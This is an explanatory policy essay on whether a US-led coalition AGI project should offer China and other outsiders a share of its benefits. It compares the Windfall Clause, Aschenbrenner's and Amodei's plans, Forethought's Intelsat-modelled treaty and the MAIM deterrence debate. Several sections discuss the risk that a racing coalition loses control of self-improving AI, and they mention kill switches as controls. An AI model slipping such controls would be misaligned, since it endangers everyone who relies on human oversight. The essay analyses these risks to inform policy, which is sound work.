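# Should a coalition AGI project promise outsiders, including China, a share of its benefits?

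## Who has proposed sharing AGI's benefits with outsiders, and in return for what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Some researchers and AI executives expect the first country to build it to gain a decisive economic and military lead, and several of them want the United States and its allies to build it together. A coalition project is an AGI project that several governments sponsor and oversee, usually with the United States in charge. Outsiders are countries that do not belong to the coalition, including rivals such as China and bystanders such as Kenya.

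An outsider could respond to a coalition AGI project by accepting a share of the benefits, if the coalition offers one, and staying out of the race. It could instead build AGI itself, or try to stop the coalition by sabotaging its work or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres. Advocates of promising a share hope to make the offer attractive enough that outsiders neither race nor attack.

Benefit-sharing means giving others money, access or products from AI without much changing the balance of power, whereas power-sharing means giving them technology, military capability or control rights that do change it. The line between them is partly technical. If the coalition gives a country API access, the country uses the model over a network while the coalition keeps the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. The coalition can then cut off access overnight. If it hands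 over the weights, the country can run the model on its own, and the coalition cannot take them back.

### Sharing because it is fair

Some people want AI's gains shared because they think it would be wrong for a few firms or countries to keep them. Under their proposals, the recipients would owe nothing in return.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI firms pledge, before any of them has a serious prospect of earning enormous profits, to donate part of any such profits. The pledge works like an income tax with brackets set as shares of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%.

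In the paper's worked example, a firm makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. The first $268 billion is exempt. The firm gives away about $24 billion of the next $2.4 trillion or so and $464 billion of the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that the pledge would have an expected cost of about $649 million in present value for a firm with a 1% chance of ever earning that much. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. A leading AI firm today could hardly assume its chances are that low, so the pledge becomes more expensive to sign as the windfall gets closer. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that firms would use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or simply refuse to pay.

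They thought the clause had one advantage over most taxes because it could pay out across borders, which might also soften international competition over AI's benefits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models that idea. In the model, rival developers decide when to deploy an AGI that may not do what they intended. If the loser keeps almost nothing, each has reason to deploy early for fear that the other will deploy first. If they split the prize equally, that reason disappears, and each can wait until its testing justifies deployment.

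An equal split between rivals differs greatly from the Windfall Clause, though. In the $5 trillion example, the firm keeps nine-tenths of its profit and the rest goes to humanity at large, not to the runner-up. Anyone who cites the model in favour of sharing with China has to defend a far larger transfer than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

The United Nations has asked for less money, but sooner. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). According to the United Nations text of the speech, he said this was less than 1% of a single tech company's annual revenue. It is also less than a hundredth of what one firm would owe for one year in the Windfall Clause example.

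He returned to the subject in July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) that he asked for greater access for the billions of people who have so far been left out of AI. He has also said he will soon present recommendations for the fund. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-supported network that would help others build AI expertise, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. China is partly a helper here, unlike in most American proposals.

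Campaigners for poorer countries want a say as well as a share of the benefits. The *Joint statement* (2026) from two civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, pressed the Geneva meeting for an approach to AI led by the Global South. Governments will take longer to agree. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij observes that the UN's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement harder. The next session is in May 2027.

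*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) mentions a more ambitious idea, a "Windfall Trust" that would hold a percentage of the returns from advanced AI for all living people. It also concedes that markets have already spread some consumer AI very widely.

### What a share can consist of

A bargain is different from a gift, because the coalition wants restraint in exchange. That limits what it can sensibly offer.

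Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sort the options into three forms:

- development resources, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods;
- access to AI systems, through applications, APIs or open models;
- money, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue.

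They call all of this benefit sharing. Under the narrower definition given above, much of the first form is really power-sharing, since a country with enough chips and training know-how can use them to build a rival model. A coalition that wants outsiders not to train frontier models, the most advanced of their day, will therefore prefer to offer money, or access that it can withdraw, rather than chips and know-how.

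Many countries, however, want the resources to build AI themselves. One motive Dennis and colleagues identify is technological self-determination: low- and middle-income countries do not want to depend on foreign systems over which they have little influence. If they took payment in return for not building, they would have to accept that dependence. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use sharing to coerce weaker ones, and that a state with geopolitical aims may find this attractive.

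They also say that sharing may be redundant. People in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If markets deliver AI's benefits anyway, outsiders have little reason to make concessions in return for a promise of them. In that case, the coalition has to offer something better than what it sells to everyone, or be ready to withhold what it now sells.

### Aschenbrenner's offer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, includes an offer to outsiders in his plan for winning the race to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will end up running the effort to build it, and he proposes two circles of partners.

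The inner circle is an alliance of democracies that would develop the technology together. He suggests Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, and compares the arrangement to the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The outer circle is much wider and includes non-democracies. Its members would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a commitment that the coalition will not use it offensively against them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept restrictions on uses with military potential. He cites as precedents Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear help in return for restraint on weapons.

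The pledge of non-aggression may matter more than the benefits. Aschenbrenner thinks that whoever led in superintelligence by a couple of years could destroy even a rival's nuclear deterrent. An outsider that accepts his offer would get protection against attack by the coalition, as well as medicine and growth.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal only "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win." He reasons that they will know by then that they cannot win, and that a deal would spare everyone a standoff or a last-ditch attack on the Western project. The coalition would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety norms.

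He rejects an earlier treaty because he thinks cheating would be too tempting. The arms-control deals of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much from a secret crash programme. By contrast, if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain a great deal from a secret programme.

This timing is the weakest part of the plan. In a note to the same chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that there will be a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy's lead becomes irreversible. Under his plan, China would have no promise of a share during that period. He also doesn't say how large the share would be or who would distribute it. The research organisation Forethought has since tried to fill these gaps with a plan modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat.

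The alliance has not formed either. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts against events up to May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on track, but the AI labs had not merged, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the US had loosened its export controls.

### Amodei's entente and its critics

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" for "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use its lead to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of the benefits (the carrot) to "a wider and wider group of countries" in return for supporting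 its strategy to promote democracy. As the group grew, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits.

So China could eventually have the full share, as one of the last to join, but it is less clear that Beijing would want it. Aschenbrenner promises noninterference, but Amodei hopes, in the same essay, that democracies will use their superior AI to provide information that autocracies cannot block. He imagines an AI in everyone's pocket with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Milošević government in Serbia. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary, describes what this could mean. Beijing would have to stop its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could build a movement for democratic reform.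 These terms are the commentator's, not Amodei's, but a Chinese official who read Amodei's essay could reasonably expect something like them.

Other critics dislike sorting countries into friends and foes. A writer in *Current Affairs*, an American magazine, calls Amodei's picture of good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", given what the US military has been doing under its current president. A bystander government that distrusts Washington as much as Beijing will see supporting the coalition as a significant concession to make for a share of AGI's benefits.

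In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a researcher at MIT, criticized the basis of the strategy. He argues that if the West scales quickly in order to win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He says companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finishes first will lose control of it and everyone will lose. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because an arms race at least leaves the winner better off than the loser.

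Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI, as most already do for drugs and aircraft, and allow every tool that meets them. Countries would not allow AGI until its makers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. Under his plan, the United States and China would adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press the rest of the world to follow.

Tegmark is criticizing the race, not the sharing of benefits, but his objection is serious for any offer that arrives only after one side has won. How serious depends on whether humanity is more at risk from losing control of AI or from permanent authoritarian rule, which a commenter on Tegmark's essay identified as the crux of the disagreement.

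Anthropic has since taken the opposite view of racing, arguing in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, that a neck-and-neck contest pushes firms and governments to neglect safety. It proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which it would secure by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. This addresses Tegmark's point about cutting corners only if the United States can open up such a lead, and Anthropic described the existing one only as "at least several months". It does not address his point that nobody yet knows how to control AGI. Anthropic favours safety talks with Chinese experts and expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing, but the paper offers China no share of the benefits.

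Amodei is stricter with China in his recent essays than in his first. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says that democracies should not sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and that a coalition could use predominance in AI to contain autocracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he proposes that the benefits go to coalition members, who would share chips freely, coordinate drug approvals and other rules so that the gains spread faster, and defend one another. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies, admit other countries that meet its standards and, ideally, end up including the whole world.

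An outsider now gets its share by joining the coalition. For a friendly country, this is a better offer than the 2024 one because it includes chips, which bring some real power. To qualify, China would now have to change how the party governs at home.

Amodei has moved closer to Tegmark on safety rules. He now wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Tegmark would apply such rules to development as well as release. By late September Amodei had published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which de Mooij at the Center on International Cooperation cites among recent public warnings about increasingly capable systems.

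### One project for everyone, or none

Other proposals would end the race by treaty. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and distribute the benefits among themselves. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti co-wrote, proposes a twenty-year prohibition on superintelligence and a joint international laboratory.

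Under plans like these, China could sign on the same terms as anyone else, without waiting for an American victory. Washington would instead have to make the sacrifice, by giving up its national lead. The MAGIC proposal does not address whether any government would agree to that.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that nobody build superintelligence until it can be done safely. The United States and China would jointly lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research. The coalition would verify compliance because the parties do not trust each other. Everyone would keep the safe AI they already have, a modest share of the benefits that does not depend on any country first winning a race to superintelligence.

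| Proposal | Who receives | What they get | What they give up | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (O'Keefe and colleagues) | Humanity at large | Donations from extreme profits | Nothing | No bar |
| UN Global Fund on AI | Developing countries | Skills, data, computing power | Nothing | Helper in a related UN network |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Countries outside the alliance, non-democracies included | Peaceful benefits and a non-aggression pledge | Superintelligence projects; some dual-use applications | An offer once a US win is clear |
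| Amodei, 2024 | A widening circle of supporters | AI's benefits | Rivalry with the democracies | Among the last to join |
| Amodei, 2026 | Coalition members | Chips, faster spread of benefits, mutual defence | AI-powered repression | No chips unless it meets the standards |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Member states | Benefits of the single project | All other advanced AI development | Open to it as a signatory |
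| Scher and colleagues | All parties | Continued access to current, safe AI | Large-scale training and dangerous research | Co-leader |

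## What outsiders would get from an Intelsat-style AGI project

Forethought's offer is far more detailed than Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's. Its note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty with equity percentages, a limit on training and a voting rule. The author calls the note work in progress, does not plan to continue the research and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In a footnote, the author also reports having become more hesitant about any international AGI project since first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may lead developers to make AI that does what they intend.

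The note's definition of AGI is also stricter than usual, since it requires the system to do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

### Members, countries in good standing and everyone else

The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on them. The founders would pay one or more AI companies to build AGI, using much larger training runs than would otherwise happen, and would try to keep a monopoly on it. Other governments and very large companies could buy in later.

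Forethought would invite China to invest in the project. It does not propose China as a founder because it presumes that Washington would refuse. It also leaves Taiwan off the list of founders, despite Taiwan's importance in chipmaking, to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization.

As a member, China would receive profits in proportion to its investment, some votes, and the right to buy frontier chips. In return, it would need the project's approval for any very large training run and would have to accept oversight to check that the resulting model could not do much AI research by itself. Because it includes access to chips, the offer is partly one of power-sharing. Forethought asks members only to invest and follow the project's rules, whereas Amodei would require China to change how it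 governs at home to get the chips.

A country that stays out can still be in good standing, which brings it:

- cheap but restricted API access to models that the project has chosen to release;
- the right to trade in AI-related and AI-made products;
- a share of the project's equity, and so of its profits;
- a pledge that AI will not be used to violate its sovereignty;
- a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, which the draft does not define.

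A country that is not in good standing gets none of these benefits, and the coalition bars it from all AI-related trade. If AGI can do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, most products will soon involve AI, and a ban on AI-related trade will be close to a full embargo.

### The two tests of good standing

An outsider must verifiably not have tried to train a model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's permission. It must also not have carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against member countries.

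The training limit of 10^27 operations is near the top of what companies do today. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or half the limit. It also estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles about every five months. Companies rarely publish these figures, and some may have passed the limit already. According to an estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos is plausibly among the first models large enough to make full use of 10^27 operations.

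But a frontier model can be trained with much less. In December, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, though the company's largest models may have used more, according to a reply. Even so, an outsider could apparently train a model as good as several of this year's Claude models with a tenth of the permitted computing power.

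In the main text of the note, outsiders agree to stop training frontier models. In the draft treaty, they agree only to keep their training below a numerical limit, and many of them could do that while staying close to the frontier. This is good for a country that wants its own AI, but a problem for the coalition. The project could lower the limit as training becomes more efficient, and Forethought expects that it might, so outsiders would be accepting a limit that others can tighten.

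The draft leaves unclear whether a training run by a private company counts against its government. This matters a great deal for China because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train its best models. The draft also gives no start date for its ban on cyberattacks. Western governments have long accused China of hacking them, so on a strict reading China would fail the test on the day the treaty took effect.

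### What China's share would be worth

Forethought divides the project's equity into four parts. The table shows what each would receive if the project distributed $1 trillion in profit.

| Holder | Equity | Part of $1 trillion | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | $150 billion | Yes |
| Later buyers | 23% | $230 billion | Governments only |
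| Countries in good standing | 10% | $100 billion | Apparently none |

The 10% for countries in good standing is a common pool. Each country gets an equal share of one half and a share of the other half in proportion to its population.

To calculate China's share, we assume that the world has 195 countries, all in good standing and sharing in the pool, and that China has 1.41 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people.

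- From the half divided by country, China gets 5% ÷ 195, or about 0.03% of the equity.
- From the half divided by population, it gets 5% × (1.41 ÷ 8.2), or about 0.86%.

Together, these come to about 0.9% of the equity. On $1 trillion of distributed profit, that is roughly $9 billion, or about $6 per resident. If the nine founders took nothing from the pool, China's share would rise to just under 1%.

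This is very little money for China, whose economy produces nearly $20 trillion a year. The United States would receive about $1,500 per resident, although it would have paid for its equity. Small countries would get much more per person than China because half of the pool doesn't depend on population. Kenya, with about 57 million people, would get around $600 million, or $11 each. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get about $25,000 each.

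The $9 billion figure excludes most of what China might care about, including API access, trade in AI products, and protection from a trade ban. It also excludes any equity China buys. On the same assumptions, each percentage point of equity would pay China $10 billion, more than its whole free share, but China would have to join the project and pay for the equity.

The equity pool mostly benefits small and poor countries. For China, good standing is valuable mainly for the access and trade it brings, and that value depends on the prices and restrictions the project sets.

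### Who decides whether a country is in good standing

Most decisions need a simple majority, and votes are proportional to equity, so the United States can make those decisions alone with its 52%. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the core of the plan as giving other countries real influence over a few important questions while the United States runs the project day to day.

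Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, how to enforce the agreement, and whether an outsider is in good standing. The United States can block any ruling on good standing, because the other members together hold only 48% of the votes.

The effect on China depends on whether outsiders start in good standing, which the draft leaves open. If they need a ruling to gain it, the United States can keep China out even when China has passed both tests. If they have it until the members remove it, the United States can protect a friendly country that has broken the rules, but needs other members' support to punish China.

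How much help the United States needs to pass major decisions depends on how the project counts votes. If it counts them as a share of all equity, the United States needs nearly 15 more percentage points. The other eight founders hold 15 between them, so it would need the support of all eight, or of some later buyers. But companies' equity carries no votes, and the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that the outsiders' pool carries none either. If only voting equity counts, the United States starts with 52 of 67 points, or 78%, and could make major decisions alone until other governments had bought 11 of the 23 points for sale.

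The main text of the note includes a safeguard against this, under which major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits that condition. An outsider's negotiators would want it restored, and they would probably want outsiders to have a say too, since none of the nine founders is a poor country or a rival of the United States.

China would be more likely to become a member than to win a disputed ruling on good standing. Excluding a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision, so under the first way of counting, Washington could not do it alone. But the draft does not list the timing or price of equity sales among the major decisions, so the American majority could apparently delay a sale to China or make it expensive.

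### How Intelsat treated its members and customers

Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global system with other countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

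Comsat managed the system and held the American share, which was 61% under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966). Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Later members could take no more than 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

That looks a lot like Forethought's 52%, but Washington needed its allies' votes more often under Intelsat. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the price of using the satellites, required 12.5 percentage points on top of the largest member's votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. The AGI draft does not list prices among its major decisions, so the United States could apparently set the price of API access by itself.

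The permanent agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973. Each member's share of the investment matched its share of the calls and broadcasts sent through the satellites, and most of its votes depended on that share. Every customer paid the same rate for the same type of service. The board could also give access to telecommunications operators in countries that had not joined, at the same rates.

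An outsider could pay to use Intelsat without promising to forgo building satellites. It got no free equity, since Intelsat's returns went to its investors. Forethought's pool and its rules on good standing are additions to the Intelsat model, so Intelsat's history offers no evidence on whether they would work.

The 1973 agreement also reduced the United States' power within Intelsat. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the board could pass a decision if all but three of its governors agreed, however large a share of the votes the opponents held. A similar rule in the AGI treaty would let nearly all the members together grant China good standing over an American objection.

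Forethought plans a second negotiation within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But when Intelsat was founded in 1964, the American lead in satellites was widely expected to shrink, and Washington gave up later influence in return for early control. The American lead in AGI might grow instead, and Forethought accepts that this would make the United States less willing to make the same trade. AGI would also be built before the second negotiation, so outsiders would get better terms only after the most important decisions had been made.

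The US government tried to use its control of rockets to prevent rival satellite systems, and in 1965 it banned the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. France and Germany still needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, but by 1979 Europe had developed its own launcher, Ariane. The 1973 agreement had also given members a procedure for setting up separate systems, in which Intelsat could only make recommendations. If an AGI project depends on chips as satellites depended on rockets, the coalition's allies as well as its rivals may look for ways around its control of chips.

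### Why the Soviet Union refused, and China eventually joined

American officials explained their plan to a Soviet delegation in Switzerland in June 1964. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, the Soviets objected to American majority control based on telephone traffic and feared that the committee could impose onerous terms on countries that joined later. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

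The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified CIA memorandum, gives three reasons. The Soviet Union would have received 0.5% of the votes, against 61% for the United States. It also disliked Intelsat's aim of a single global system, which it thought hostile to its own satellites. Finally, it objected that members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a rule that excluded East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China.

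The Soviet Union responded with Intersputnik, a rival organisation in which every country had one vote. By 1972 Intersputnik had nine members, all Communist, while Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites. The Soviet Union was still testing a prototype for its own system. The CIA thought the equal votes would mean little in practice, because only Moscow had the rockets and satellites. An AGI project would have a similar problem, with half its computing power on American soil. Forethought's proposal therefore includes kill switches and divided model weights.

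By then Moscow had become more practical. Soviet officials were asking how non-members could use Intelsat commercially, and the American and Soviet governments had agreed to run part of their emergency hotline through its satellites. The Soviet Union was willing to use Intelsat as a customer but not to join it as a junior partner.

China's free share of the AGI project would be about 0.9%, apparently without votes, which is hardly more attractive than the 0.5% share of Intelsat that the Soviet Union refused. China could buy a larger stake, but even buying all the equity for sale, 23% of the total, would not give it a veto if the project calculated voting shares as a percentage of all equity. China also has a better alternative to joining than the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union had no communications satellite when it was invited to join Intelsat, whereas Chinese AI companies are only months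 behind American ones.

The government in Taipei was among Intelsat's early signatories, as the Republic of China. Beijing joined later, after it had taken China's seat in the International Telecommunication Union from Taipei. The dispute over who represented China mattered as much as any share of the profits, which supports Forethought's caution about making Taiwan a founder.

### Where the comparison with AGI fails

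Intelsat shows that the United States can set up a joint project quickly, with a small group of allies and unequal votes, and still attract most of the world. As Forethought describes, the United States included poor countries partly to keep them from becoming Communist. It also needed agreement on radio frequencies from an international body where every country had one vote, and it needed ground stations in many countries to build a global network.

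An AGI project would need much less from Kenya than Intelsat did. Kenya is unlikely to train a model using close to 10^27 operations, and it makes none of the equipment needed to produce advanced chips. The Netherlands does make such equipment, which gives it more bargaining power over AGI than it had over satellites. But the Netherlands would be a founder, so that power would improve its own terms without improving those for outsiders.

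The benefits for poorer countries also lasted only as long as richer members supported them. Because Intelsat charged all countries the same prices, poor countries also paid less when competition lowered charges in rich ones. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to court poorer countries, and competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had grown. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

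The largest difference between Intelsat and an AGI project is military. Armed forces used satellites, but they built separate systems for their secret communications, and a country outside Intelsat could still defend itself. The Soviet Union could refuse its 0.5% share, build a worse network and remain a superpower. If AGI gives its owners the military advantage Aschenbrenner expects, China could not safely make the same choice. It would have to weigh API access and $9 billion against the possibility that the project would make its nuclear deterrent useless.

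## Whether a share would stop outsiders racing, building rivals or attacking the project

An outsider would compare the coalition's offer with what it could get by racing. A formula can illustrate the comparison, though nobody could measure the quantities in it.

If the country accepts, the coalition keeps its promise with probability q and hands over a share worth B. Otherwise the coalition dominates the country, which loses L. If the country races, it spends C on the attempt and wins a prize worth W with probability p. If it fails, it also loses L.

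Accepting is worth qB − (1 − q)L, and racing is worth pW − (1 − p)L − C. Accepting is at least as good as racing when:

q(B + L) ≥ p(W + L) − C

The table shows the lowest q at which a country would accept a share of 10 or 20. The prize is 50 and racing costs 5 in both cases. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Lowest q if B = 10 | Lowest q if B = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contest (p = 0.3, L = 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
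| Survival at stake (p = 0.3, L = 100) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Survival at stake, stronger racer (p = 0.5, L = 100) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Survival at stake, weaker racer (p = 0.1, L = 100) | 0.09 | 0.08 |

In the commercial contest, a country offered a share worth 10 would accept only if it were certain the coalition would pay. Doubling the share halves the required probability of payment. When survival is at stake, doubling the share makes little difference, because the share is small compared with the loss (L). The country mostly compares the chance that the coalition will keep its word (q) with its own chance of winning the race (p), and the q it requires gets closer to p as L grows.

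Lowering an outsider's chance of winning discourages it from racing far more than raising its share does. A coalition that cared only about discouraging races would therefore do better to tighten chip controls than to double its offer. A country like Kenya, which has almost no chance of winning, would accept any share. But it was never going to race, so the coalition would be offering it a share in return for something else, such as diplomatic support or a refusal to host a rival's data centres.

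The formula doesn't include the value of finishing a close second. A country that finished a few months behind might still have good enough AI to defend itself, so its loss would be much smaller than L. That makes racing more attractive to China than it appears in the table.

It also leaves out sabotage. A country that can't win and doesn't trust the coalition could try to stop anyone from winning soon. Chip controls make this more tempting, because they reduce a rival's chance of winning but leave it just as afraid of losing. Under Forethought's proposal, an attacker would lose its good standing and therefore its API access, but that won't do much to deter a country that expects the coalition to dominate it anyway.

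### Why a rival might attack before the benefits arrive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that anyone who bids for AI dominance should expect sabotage. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM): states will disable a rival's project if it threatens to give that rival a monopoly on power, and knowing this should discourage them from starting one.

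Their argument begins with AI that does AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A country that lost control of the process would endanger everyone, while one that kept control might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or shoot down incoming missiles, and its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them.

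A rival has reason to stop the project even if it trusts the people running it, because the coalition could intend to pay every outsider its share and still lose control of the AI that was meant to fund those payments.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotaging a project would be much easier than protecting one. A rival could start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, strike data centres. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny calling for attacks. They want states to make the standoff safer by agreeing on what would provoke a response, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

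This is why Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission recommended in 2024. They say the plan assumes that rivals will accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of human extinction, without trying to prevent it. Satellites could easily spot the site, and many of its top researchers would be Chinese nationals.

They treat an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a less popular version of the same monopoly strategy, but don't rebut it separately. Their objection also applies to Forethought's project, because nine friendly governments seeking a monopoly on AGI would look almost as threatening to Beijing as one. China's membership could make a difference if it gave Beijing enough control over what the project did.

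"Negotiated benefit-sharing" appears only in the paper's conclusion, which describes a later period of détente. By then, states have settled into the standoff, adopted inspections to reduce the risk of attack, and grown rich enough from ordinary AI to want better relations. They could then start a joint project to slowly let AI improve itself, under multilateral supervision and with very little tolerance for risk. The benefit-sharing would be part of that project.

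If this is right, Aschenbrenner's timing is dangerous, because he would make China an offer once an American victory was clear, which is about when China would have most reason to attack. Forethought's offer would come earlier, but the coalition would keep racing towards AGI while outsiders waited for their profits. An early offer could still help if the coalition also limited its own project. China would then know what it could gain from a peaceful end to the standoff, and would have a reason to negotiate over inspections.

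### Would anyone carry out the threat?

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the threat of attack is credible, and Mazarr summarises their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, because there is no obvious threshold at which that progress becomes dangerous. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could also block the attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a mistake could start a war.

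The RAND researchers also argue that a state has little reason to give up its project under threat, because it would lose about as much by stopping as by having a rival wreck the project. This is a good argument for promising a share, because stopping becomes the better choice if states that stop receive something that states under attack don't.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. They also doubt that governments have the foresight to act in time, or that a threat of sabotage could deter as reliably as the threat of nuclear retaliation.

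Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that most of the dangers the critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI does the research, but most projections give rivals months or years to respond before that research produces superintelligence. They add that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, so it does not need guaranteed retaliation as nuclear deterrence does. Threats also do not have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, but other countries still seem unwilling to risk provoking one.

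They also write that Russia would not "take solace in American assurances" that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. A share of the profits would presumably not reassure Russia much either.

Delaney later tried to put numbers on the disagreement in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment from an American monopoly on superintelligence at about 70%. If it did, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

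These are one researcher's guesses, but a coalition could hardly ignore a one-in-four chance of that kind of confrontation. Delaney also thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably limit its own AI if the United States slowed down too. Each side would then get the other's restraint without having to wait for promised benefits.

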